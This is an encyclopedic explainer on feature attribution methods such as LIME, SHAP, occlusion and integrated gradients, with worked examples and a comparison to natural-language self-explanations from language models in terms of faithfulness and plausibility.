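# Feature attribution methods such as LIME, and how they compare with natural-language explanations

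## Two ways to explain a prediction

A feature attribution method explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a standard example. A natural-language explanation gives reasons in sentences, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such explanations for their own answers. People want both kinds of explanation because a modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a doctor or a judge cannot learn why it produced that output by reading them.

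Many of the models that researchers explain in this way are classifiers, functions f that take an input x and return the probability that x belongs to some class. If x is a film review and the class is "positive", then f(x) = 0.91 means the model gives the review a 91 per cent probability of being positive. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, treats each class separately when there are several, so f(x) is always a single number. The paper defines "explaining a prediction" as showing a person text or pictures that make clear how parts of the input relate to the model's output. A list of scores and a paragraph of prose both meet this definition.

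LIME, introduced in 2016, runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, in which the feature scores add up to roughly the model's output. They proposed SHAP, which sets the scores by a rule from game theory. Work on prose explanations advanced in 2018, when Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *e-SNLI*, paid crowd workers to explain the labels of some 570,000 sentence pairs and trained networks to output a label with an explanation. Chat models later began to explain their answers without being asked. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was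 positive or negative. ChatGPT answered "positive" and added that phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" suggested admiration. The paper calls this a self-explanation, meaning any explanation that a model generates of its own answer, whether in sentences or as a list of important words.

### Scores, highlights and sentences

A feature is any part of the input that an explanation can score, such as a word in a text, a patch of similar pixels in an image, or a column in a table. The model may compute with something else. Text classifiers, for example, often turn words into long vectors of numbers that no reader could interpret, so Ribeiro and colleagues score the presence or absence of whole words instead. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation is a short list of symptoms with scores. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu, while "no fatigue"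 counts against it. A doctor can compare the size and sign of each score with what she knows about flu.

A natural-language explanation can state facts that are not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, call this kind of explanation "free-text" and define it as a written justification that need not keep to the words of the input. In one of their examples, from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a race dog running on a track, the second has the dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Both "track" and "yard" are in the input, so an attribution method could give both a high score, but the fact that connects them is not, and a reader of the scores would have to supply it. A natural-language explanation can also attempt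 to describe how the model processes the input features, whereas attribution over the input shows only which features are important, as Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) note in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*.

The highlighted passage falls between the scored list and the sentence, since it selects words from the input without scoring them. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews. The generator marks each word of a review as selected or not, and the encoder predicts the reviewer's rating from the selected words alone. Training penalises long or scattered selections, so the generator usually selects a few short phrases. In the paper's illustration, a beer gets five stars for its look, and the highlight is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

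Lei and colleagues say a highlight should be short and enough on its own for the model to reach nearly the same prediction. Later work added that it should contain *all* the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović show the difference with a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends with the reviewer refusing to waste any more words on it. "Extraordinarily horrendous" is enough for the label "negative". But even without that phrase, the refusal shows that the review is negative, so a highlight of the phrase alone misses some of the evidence.

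A scored list contains more than a highlight does. Anyone can turn scores into a highlight by keeping the words with the largest ones, but nobody can recover the scores from a highlight, or learn from it that some word counted against the prediction. (Lei and colleagues called their selections "rationales". Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlights", since "rationale" suggests a human-like intent. The literature also uses "free-text rationale" for an explanation in sentences, so the word alone does not settle which format a paper is about.)

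Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, rank explanation formats by how abstract they are, with scores over input words near the bottom and sentences higher up. They think more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely. They call the ranking approximate, and a list of word scores can also be wrong.

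### The "not bad" example

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The film was not bad" and returns the probability that it is positive. We then delete "not", "bad", or both, and run the classifier again on each altered copy. These copies are called perturbations.

| Words kept | Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not" and "bad" | The film was not bad | 0.8 |
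| "not" only | The film was not | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | The film was bad | 0.2 |
| neither | The film was | 0.5 |

The predicted probability of "positive" is 0.5 when neither word is present. "Not" alone lowers it slightly and "bad" alone lowers it a lot, but together they raise it to 0.8, so the evidence for "positive" lies in their combination.

A feature attribution for this review would assign one number to "not" and one to "bad". If both are positive, the reader learns that both words contributed to the verdict, and how much each contributed according to the method. But adding "not" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4 when "bad" is absent and raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 when "bad" is present. A single score for "not" cannot express both effects, so any method that outputs one number per word has to compromise between them, and methods differ in how they do so.

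A highlight would mark "not bad" and stop there.

A natural-language explanation might be, "The review is positive because 'not' reverses 'bad'." This states how the two words combine, which the two scores could not do. But the reader cannot tell from it whether the model returned 0.8 or 0.99, or what "not" does by itself. More seriously, anyone who knows English could write that sentence without running the classifier, and it would sound just as plausible for a classifier that returns 0.8 for every review containing the word "film".

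### Post-hoc, local and global explanations

A post-hoc explanation is produced for a model that wasn't built to be interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts it with transparency, where a person understands the model's mechanism directly, as with a short list of rules or a linear model with few weights. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He classes both LIME and natural-language explanations as post-hoc. Both can be produced after training without reducing the model's accuracy, and both may be informative without revealing how the model works. Human explanations are also post-hoc in this sense. Lipton writes that, for all anyone knows, people decide by one process and explain by another.

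*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) instead classifies explanations by when they are produced. A "self-explaining" approach produces the explanation as part of making the prediction, while a post-hoc approach needs a further operation afterwards. A chat model that writes its answer and its reasons in one reply is hard to place in this scheme. If the test is how the model was built, a general-purpose chat model's self-explanations are post-hoc, because nobody designed the model to be interpretable.

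The other common distinction is scope. A local explanation covers the prediction for one input, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Of the 50 papers in the 2020 survey, 46 offer local explanations, which is unsurprising because the survey set out to cover explanations that justify particular predictions. LIME is local, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter for one input may not matter in general, and vice versa. This is easier to forget with a prose explanation than with scores, which sit beside the words of one particular review. "'Not' reverses 'bad'" sounds like a rule that the model follows everywhere, even though it was offered to explain only one output of 0.8.

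### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that many earlier papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process behind its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

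Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on a model's decisions. Its explanations may be plausible, but there is no assurance that they are faithful, because training rewards the generator for sounding like the people who wrote the examples, whether or not the text matches what the model did. Four years earlier, Lipton raised the same concern about a system that described a game-playing program's strategy in words learned from human players. Plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst combination when much depends on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible, she has less reason to question it than she would a clumsy one.

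The opposite combination, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, is often more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on it would list the ID number among the reasons, and the developer could see that the model is broken because an ID number makes no medical sense as a reason. An explanation that mentioned only symptoms would have looked more plausible but hidden the fault.

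People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Suppose a system marks random content words as important whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, yet every explanation would be false. High agreement with human annotators also shows only that an explanation is plausible. Lei and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the words their best model selected for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, but the case for faithfulness has to rest on the fact that the encoder received only the selected words.

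Even plausibility is not simple to measure. Researchers usually have people rate the explanation, or they compare it with one that a person wrote. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the result depends on who is asked. A layperson may be convinced by a diagnosis full of technical terms when a doctor would see the flaw in it. On subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, people also give different and equally valid reasons, so a single reference explanation is a poor standard for comparison.

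Chat models have made the distinction more pressing, because they are best at producing fluent text. Herrewijnen and colleagues judge self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because a language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that the demand for user-friendly explanations may be making them less faithful. This trend is a conjecture, but there is a real incentive to favor plausibility over faithfulness, because users can hardly ever check whether an explanation that reads well is true of the model.

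Attribution is not faithful by default. The two scores for "not bad" would at least come from running the classifier, which a natural-language explanation need not do, but a method can query a model and still summarise the results badly. Building an interpretable model does not guarantee faithfulness either. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, hold that explanations designed into a model are more faithful than post-hoc ones. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. They cite attention weights, which many researchers read as explanations until experiments cast doubt on them.

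Perfect faithfulness is out of reach. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single input, rather than whether it is faithful. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of self-explanations did vary with the model, the task and the type of explanation requested.

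## How LIME produces an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour only near one particular input, a property they call local fidelity. LIME fits a simple model to its altered copies of the input as a surrogate for the complex model, and the surrogate's coefficients are the feature scores. LIME doesn't use the complex model's internals, so it works on any classifier that the user can query.

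### The algorithm

LIME first rewrites the input x as a list x′ of ones and zeros, called the "interpretable representation". The list has one entry for each distinct word in a text or each patch of an image, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For tables, LIME splits each column's values into ranges, by default the quartiles of the training data, and 1 means that the value lies in the same range as the original value. The original input is therefore always a list of ones.

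LIME then makes perturbed copies of the input by switching some of the ones to zeros at random. The text version, as described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), picks a number of distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post introducing the method, gives the example of "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie" and "I movie". In an image, LIME greys out the absent patches. Few of these copies resemble the model's training data, a problem for perturbation methods generally. LIME runs the classifier on each copy z and records f(z). The default for text is 5,000 copies.

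Copies close to the original should matter more than distant ones, so each receives a weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the copy gets further away. With a small σ only near-identical copies count, and with a large σ they all count about equally. For text, D is the cosine distance between the two lists of ones and zeros, which depends only on the fraction of words deleted. At the default width, a copy with half its words missing has a weight of about 0.5, and one with nine-tenths missing about 0.02.

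The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss L is the weighted sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the classifier's output and the surrogate's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for g, where each feature present adds its score to the output, though g could also be a small decision tree, with its depth as the penalty. For their linear models, the penalty is zero if the model uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation.

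Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME approximates. It first runs Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. A heavy penalty forces all coefficients to zero, and as the penalty relaxes, features enter the model a few at a time. LIME keeps K of them and discards the penalty. It then fits the final scores by weighted least squares on those K features alone. (The current text software uses ridge regression for the last step, which shrinks large coefficients slightly. Mardaoui and Garreau show that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words the shrinkage is negligible.)

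LIME spends almost all its computing time querying the model. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. A large chat model requires even more computation.

### The "not bad" example, worked through

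Take the review "The film was not bad" again, and let LIME vary only "not" and "bad". Only four copies are possible, so it can use each of them once instead of drawing at random. Suppose that the kernel gives weight 1 to the full review, 0.5 to each copy with one word missing, and 0.1 to the copy with both missing. LIME then looks for a constant c, a score a for "not" and a score b for "bad" that minimise

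1·(0.8 − c − a − b)² + 0.5·(0.4 − c − a)² + 0.5·(0.2 − c − b)² + 0.1·(0.5 − c)²

The solution is c = 0.03, a = 0.46 and b = 0.26.

| Words kept | Weight | Classifier's probability | Surrogate's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| "not" only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| "bad" only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

A reader of the two scores would conclude that both words push the review towards "positive", "not" more strongly than "bad". Although "bad" is normally a negative word, it gets a positive score here because deleting it from the full review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.4, and LIME gives most weight to versions close to the full review.

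Each score is a weighted average of the word's two opposite effects. "Not" adds 0.6 when "bad" is present and subtracts 0.1 when it is absent, so weights of 80 and 20 per cent give 0.46. "Bad" adds 0.4 when "not" is present and subtracts 0.3 when it is absent, and the same weights give 0.26. The surrogate has no term for the two words together, so it cannot represent their interaction.

The average depends on the weights. Halving σ² squares every weight, giving 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The split becomes roughly 95:5, and the scores rise to 0.57 for "not" and 0.37 for "bad". A very wide kernel gives all four copies equal weight, so the split becomes 50:50 and the scores fall to 0.25 and 0.05. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but "bad" appears to be a substantial reason for the verdict with the narrowest kernel and almost no reason with the widest.

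The length limit matters too. With K = 1, LIME would keep only "not" and refit, and its score would be 0.42.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models where they already knew which features each prediction used. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, restricting each model to at most ten features for any one review. They then measured what share of those features appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered over 90 per cent for both kinds of model on both datasets. A simpler method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, where deleting one word often has no effect.

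This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in small models. It doesn't show whether the scores are the right size, because a word counts as recovered wherever it appears in the list. Logistic regression also suits a linear surrogate unusually well.

The next experiment simulated users who considered a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and tested whether they could correctly identify which predictions to trust by discounting those features. LIME's F1 score, which combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that were trusted, was between 91.8 and 96.7 across four classifiers and two datasets. The closest competitor, a gradient-based method, scored 81.7 to 94.3, so LIME's lead was sometimes small. The word-deletion method scored only 45.0 to 58.1, but the simulated users applied a stricter rule to it, rejecting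 any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word.

The experiments with real people are better known. The "20 newsgroups" dataset of online posts is often used to train classifiers to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many words removed that would not help classify other texts. They tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

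| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The first classifier had the higher test accuracy but was the worse of the two. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly. They did better with LIME than with the word-deletion method, though both kinds of explanation helped.

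The workers also did better when the six posts were well chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues call their selection procedure submodular pick. It runs LIME on every candidate input and gives each word an overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute scores. It first picks the input whose explanation has the highest total word importance, then keeps adding the input that contributes the most importance not yet covered, until it has as many explanations as a person is willing to read. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. The method has no obvious equivalent for images, because a patch in one photograph does not correspond to a patch in another.

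Another group of workers improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of three rounds, and its accuracy on the new web pages rose substantially. The work took just under eleven minutes per classifier. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. With submodular pick, 174 of the roughly 200 deleted words were chosen by at least half of the workers.

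In the last study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image contained snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one wolf misclassified as a husky and one husky misclassified as a wolf, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches. Independent evaluators then judged whether each student had mentioned snow or background.

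| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, even for a small sample. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group saw the photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may come from seeing the photographs a second time. The study also used only a bad classifier, so it shows that LIME can help people reject a bad model but not whether they would have kept trusting a good one.

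### What a linear surrogate leaves out

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the interpretable representation cannot capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, greying out patches will not reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and showing the result to the user.

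Checking the fit is worthwhile, but a surrogate can fit fairly well and still miss an interaction between words. In the "not bad" example, the surrogate accounts for about 76 per cent of the weighted variation in the classifier's output. Its one large error is on the copy with neither word, where it predicts 0.03 and the classifier returns 0.5. That copy has a low weight, so the error counts for less in the fit. Users can also check the scores directly by deleting words and rerunning the model. In the blog post, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words brings the probability close to the predicted 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

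Mardaoui and Garreau derived the exact scores that text LIME converges to as the number of copies grows, and many of their results are favorable. If a model only detects whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which helps with random forests because a forest averages many trees. For a linear model, a word's score is roughly proportional to the model's coefficient times the word's value in the input.

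Their formulas also show in general how LIME loses interactions between words. For example, a model might output 1 only if two particular words are both present. If the text is long and the kernel is wide, LIME gives each of those words a score of about 0.5 and the rest almost nothing. A model that adds 0.5 for each of the two words gets the same scores. When one word is missing, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 0.5, but a reader of the LIME explanations could not tell the two models apart.

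### Choosing the kernel width

The width σ is a separate problem, because the user has to set it and nobody knows how. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the version of LIME for tabular data on the easiest case, a model that is itself linear. Their model, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, used two of its ten features. With a width of 1 and 10,000 samples, LIME correctly scored the other eight features at about zero, but it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model relies on both equally. When they changed the width to 0.53, the score of x₂ fell to about zero.

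This happens because tabular LIME compares values inside a range with values outside it. The score of x₂ reflects the difference between the average x₂ of the weighted samples in the same quartile as the original and the average of those in the other quartiles. Changing the width moves the centre of the weighted samples. If the centre lands exactly in the middle of the quartile, the high and low values balance and the two averages are equal. x₂ then drops out of the explanation, even though the model depends on it heavily. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the scores. They also prove that the surrogate's prediction at the original input generally has an error that more samples will not remove.

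Their analysis measures distance between the actual values, whereas the standard software measures it between the lists of ones and zeros, so 0.53 has no special meaning for users of the package. But the underlying problem also occurs with text. Mardaoui and Garreau explained a prediction with the standard text settings and varied only the width. The word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and are unimpressed by the default of 0.25. A user who runs LIME once at the default would not see that the sign of a score can change with the width.

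### Different scores from repeated runs

Even at a fixed kernel width, two runs of LIME can give different scores, because each draws its own random copies. Suppose that in the "not bad" example LIME drew ten copies and got the full review three times, "not" alone once, "bad" alone three times and neither word three times. With the original kernel weights, "not" would score 0.49 instead of 0.46, and "bad" would score 0.14 instead of 0.26. More draws would bring the scores back toward 0.46 and 0.26. With 40 words, however, there are about a trillion possible copies, and 5,000 draws cover very few of them.

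*Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Researchers found it in every kind of data. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that repeated explanations of a single prediction, made by a random forest trained on breast cancer data, ranked even the top three features in different orders. The Lasso step adds to the instability because a small change in the copies can cause it to select a spurious feature. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out another source of randomness in the table version, which chooses a range for each column and then draws a random value from within that range.

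LIME's explanations vary less for text. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared explanations of three neural text classifiers made with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies against those made with the default 5,000. Average similarity was 84.0 and 82.0 per cent on two datasets and 71.5 per cent on the third, and it was lower for longer documents. The differences shrank as the number of copies grew. Burger and colleagues also note that some earlier work used only 500 copies, which makes LIME look less stable than it is at its defaults. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, and the scores clustered around the values their theory predicted.

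LIME's explanation of an image can change substantially with the random seed. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained the same image twice with different seeds, using 16,384 perturbed copies each time. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the surrogate's fit to the model was close to zero.

Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to the weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to protect it from sampling noise. With the default width of 0.25 and the Euclidean distance, a copy of a 20-patch image has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ if one patch is missing and about 10⁻⁷⁰ if half are missing. LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so nearly all copies are missing about half. Only about two in 100,000 are missing one patch or none, so a run of 16,384 copies will usually contain no such copy. The weights in the regression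 are then so small that its penalty on large coefficients pulls every score towards zero, and chance determines the ranking of what remains. The same width reduces the weights far less for text, where LIME uses the cosine distance and a copy with half its words missing keeps a weight of about 0.5.

### Attempts to repair LIME

The easiest way to make the explanation reproducible is to fix the random seed, so that every run draws the same perturbed copies of the input. This does not make the explanation more accurate. A different seed would still give different scores, but the user no longer sees the disagreement.

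Drawing more copies addresses the cause of the inconsistency, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. However, the number their proof requires is too large to be useful in practice, because it rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and exponentially as the width shrinks. *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know how many copies are enough without running LIME repeatedly. Computing time also rises in proportion to the number of copies, and *BayLIME* (2020) observes that the only effective way to speed LIME up is to query the model less, which makes the inconsistency worse.

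Users can measure how much LIME's explanations vary by running it several times on the same input. *BayLIME* uses Kendall's W, which is 1 when all runs rank the features identically and 0 when they do not agree at all. It also measures how much each feature's score varies, because runs can agree on the ranking but differ in the scores. These checks are sensible for a single important decision, but *Green LIME* points out that repeating LIME takes a lot of computation, and some applications need an explanation as soon as the model makes its prediction.

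DLIME, a variant for tables, avoids random copies by fitting the surrogate to real training examples similar to the input, which it finds by clustering. The same input therefore always gets the same explanation. But *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few training examples, and people may most want explanations for unusual cases. DLIME also needs the training data, which users of someone else's model rarely have.

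Tan and colleagues' repair, GLIME, draws copies near the original from the start. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and gives all the copies equal weight. They prove that this produces the same scores as LIME with far fewer copies. GLIME is the best-founded of these repairs because it removes the cause they identified, but it still has the problem with the width, σ. At σ = 0.25 the probability is about 0.9999999, so almost every copy is the untouched image. The explanation can then be perfectly repeatable while revealing almost nothing about any one patch. At σ = 1 the probability is 0.73, and the copies do differ.

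GLIME can also add slight random noise to the image instead of removing patches. LIME's scores depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a removed patch, so they can change if the user picks black instead of a blur. Adding noise requires no baseline, and Tan and colleagues report that the surrogate fits the model better near the original image. But the scores then describe how the model responds to small changes in the pixels, which may differ from how it would respond if the snow behind the husky were gone.

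*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many other variants, including versions for graph networks, survival models and health data recorded over time, and versions that change how LIME cuts an image into patches. Most repairs for instability aim to make LIME return the same scores each time, but a perfectly stable score for "not" would still hide its interaction with "bad".

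## Other attribution methods, and their use on language models

LIME scores a word by taking a weighted average of its effects. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients rely on other comparisons, so they can give the same word different scores even when every score is calculated correctly.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, deletes one feature, runs the model again and takes the fall in the output as that feature's score. In "The film was not bad", deleting "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.2, so "not" scores 0.6. Deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4. A text of n words needs only n + 1 queries, with no random draws and no kernel width to choose. (LIME's scores for the example approach 0.6 and 0.4 as its kernel narrows, because the copies with one word missing then count for far more than the copy with both missing.)

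An occlusion score is a measured difference, so anyone can check it by deleting the word. But each score describes a single deletion, and the sum of the scores has no useful meaning. Here they sum to 1.0, more than the entire output, because each word gets full credit for an effect that needs both. When a text contains the same evidence twice, the scores can instead be too low. In the review discussed earlier, the reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends by refusing to waste more words on it. A classifier might still return "negative" with either passage deleted, and occlusion would then score both at about zero, although together they determine the classification.

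### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The method starts from an input with no features, adds them one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the output. The credit depends on the order in which features are added, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

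| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The two values sum to 0.3, which is exactly the difference between the output for the full review (0.8) and the output with neither word (0.5). With M features, the value of feature i is

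φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that they are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores, added to the output for an empty input, give the model's actual output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties, and in the "not bad" example its surrogate predicts 0.75 for the full review instead of 0.8.

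The theorem is a good reason to use Shapley values for dividing up a total, but not for finding out what happens when "bad" is deleted, which occlusion measures directly. The theorem also doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be "absent". SHAP defines f(S) as the model's average output given the known features. Software usually estimates this by assuming that the features are independent and filling in the missing ones with values from other data. In a table of loan applicants, that can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

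Computing the values exactly takes 2ᴹ outputs, which is impractical for all but the shortest texts. KernelSHAP estimates them with LIME's own regression. It drops the penalty for complexity and replaces LIME's distance-based weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features present in the altered copy and C(M, |z′|) is the number of different copies with that many features. For the full input and the empty input the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. In the "not bad" example this fixes the constant at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at 0.3. The copies with one word each get a weight of 0.5, and least squares then gives 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", the same as averaging over the orders.

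These weights differ greatly from LIME's. With ten features, a copy with one feature missing has a weight of 0.1, a copy with five missing has about 0.0014, and a copy with nine missing has 0.1 again. LIME would give the nearly empty copy very little weight. KernelSHAP has no kernel width, so its scores can't flip with that setting as LIME's did for the word "came". For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. In the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, where one choice of width made LIME drop x₂, SHAP gives x₂ a score of zero only if x₂ is at its average. The user still has to choose a baseline, and on long inputs KernelSHAP has to draw random copies as LIME does.

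### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Gradients take little compute and are already used to train neural networks, so they are an obvious source of scores, but they can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which suggests that x doesn't matter, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

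Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole way from a baseline input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. In the small example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(r), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the user can check whether the scores add up to the right total. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output curves sharply.

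The baseline should contain no signal. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for images, and for text they set every word's vector to zero. No actual text corresponds to all-zero vectors, but they defend the choice because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They also used the method to find faults in networks. They found that a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer required treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

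Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers change from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients were the only method with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each of which is met only by integrated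 gradients within a class of methods. Shapley values are also unique under their own conditions, so uniqueness doesn't help a user choose between the two.

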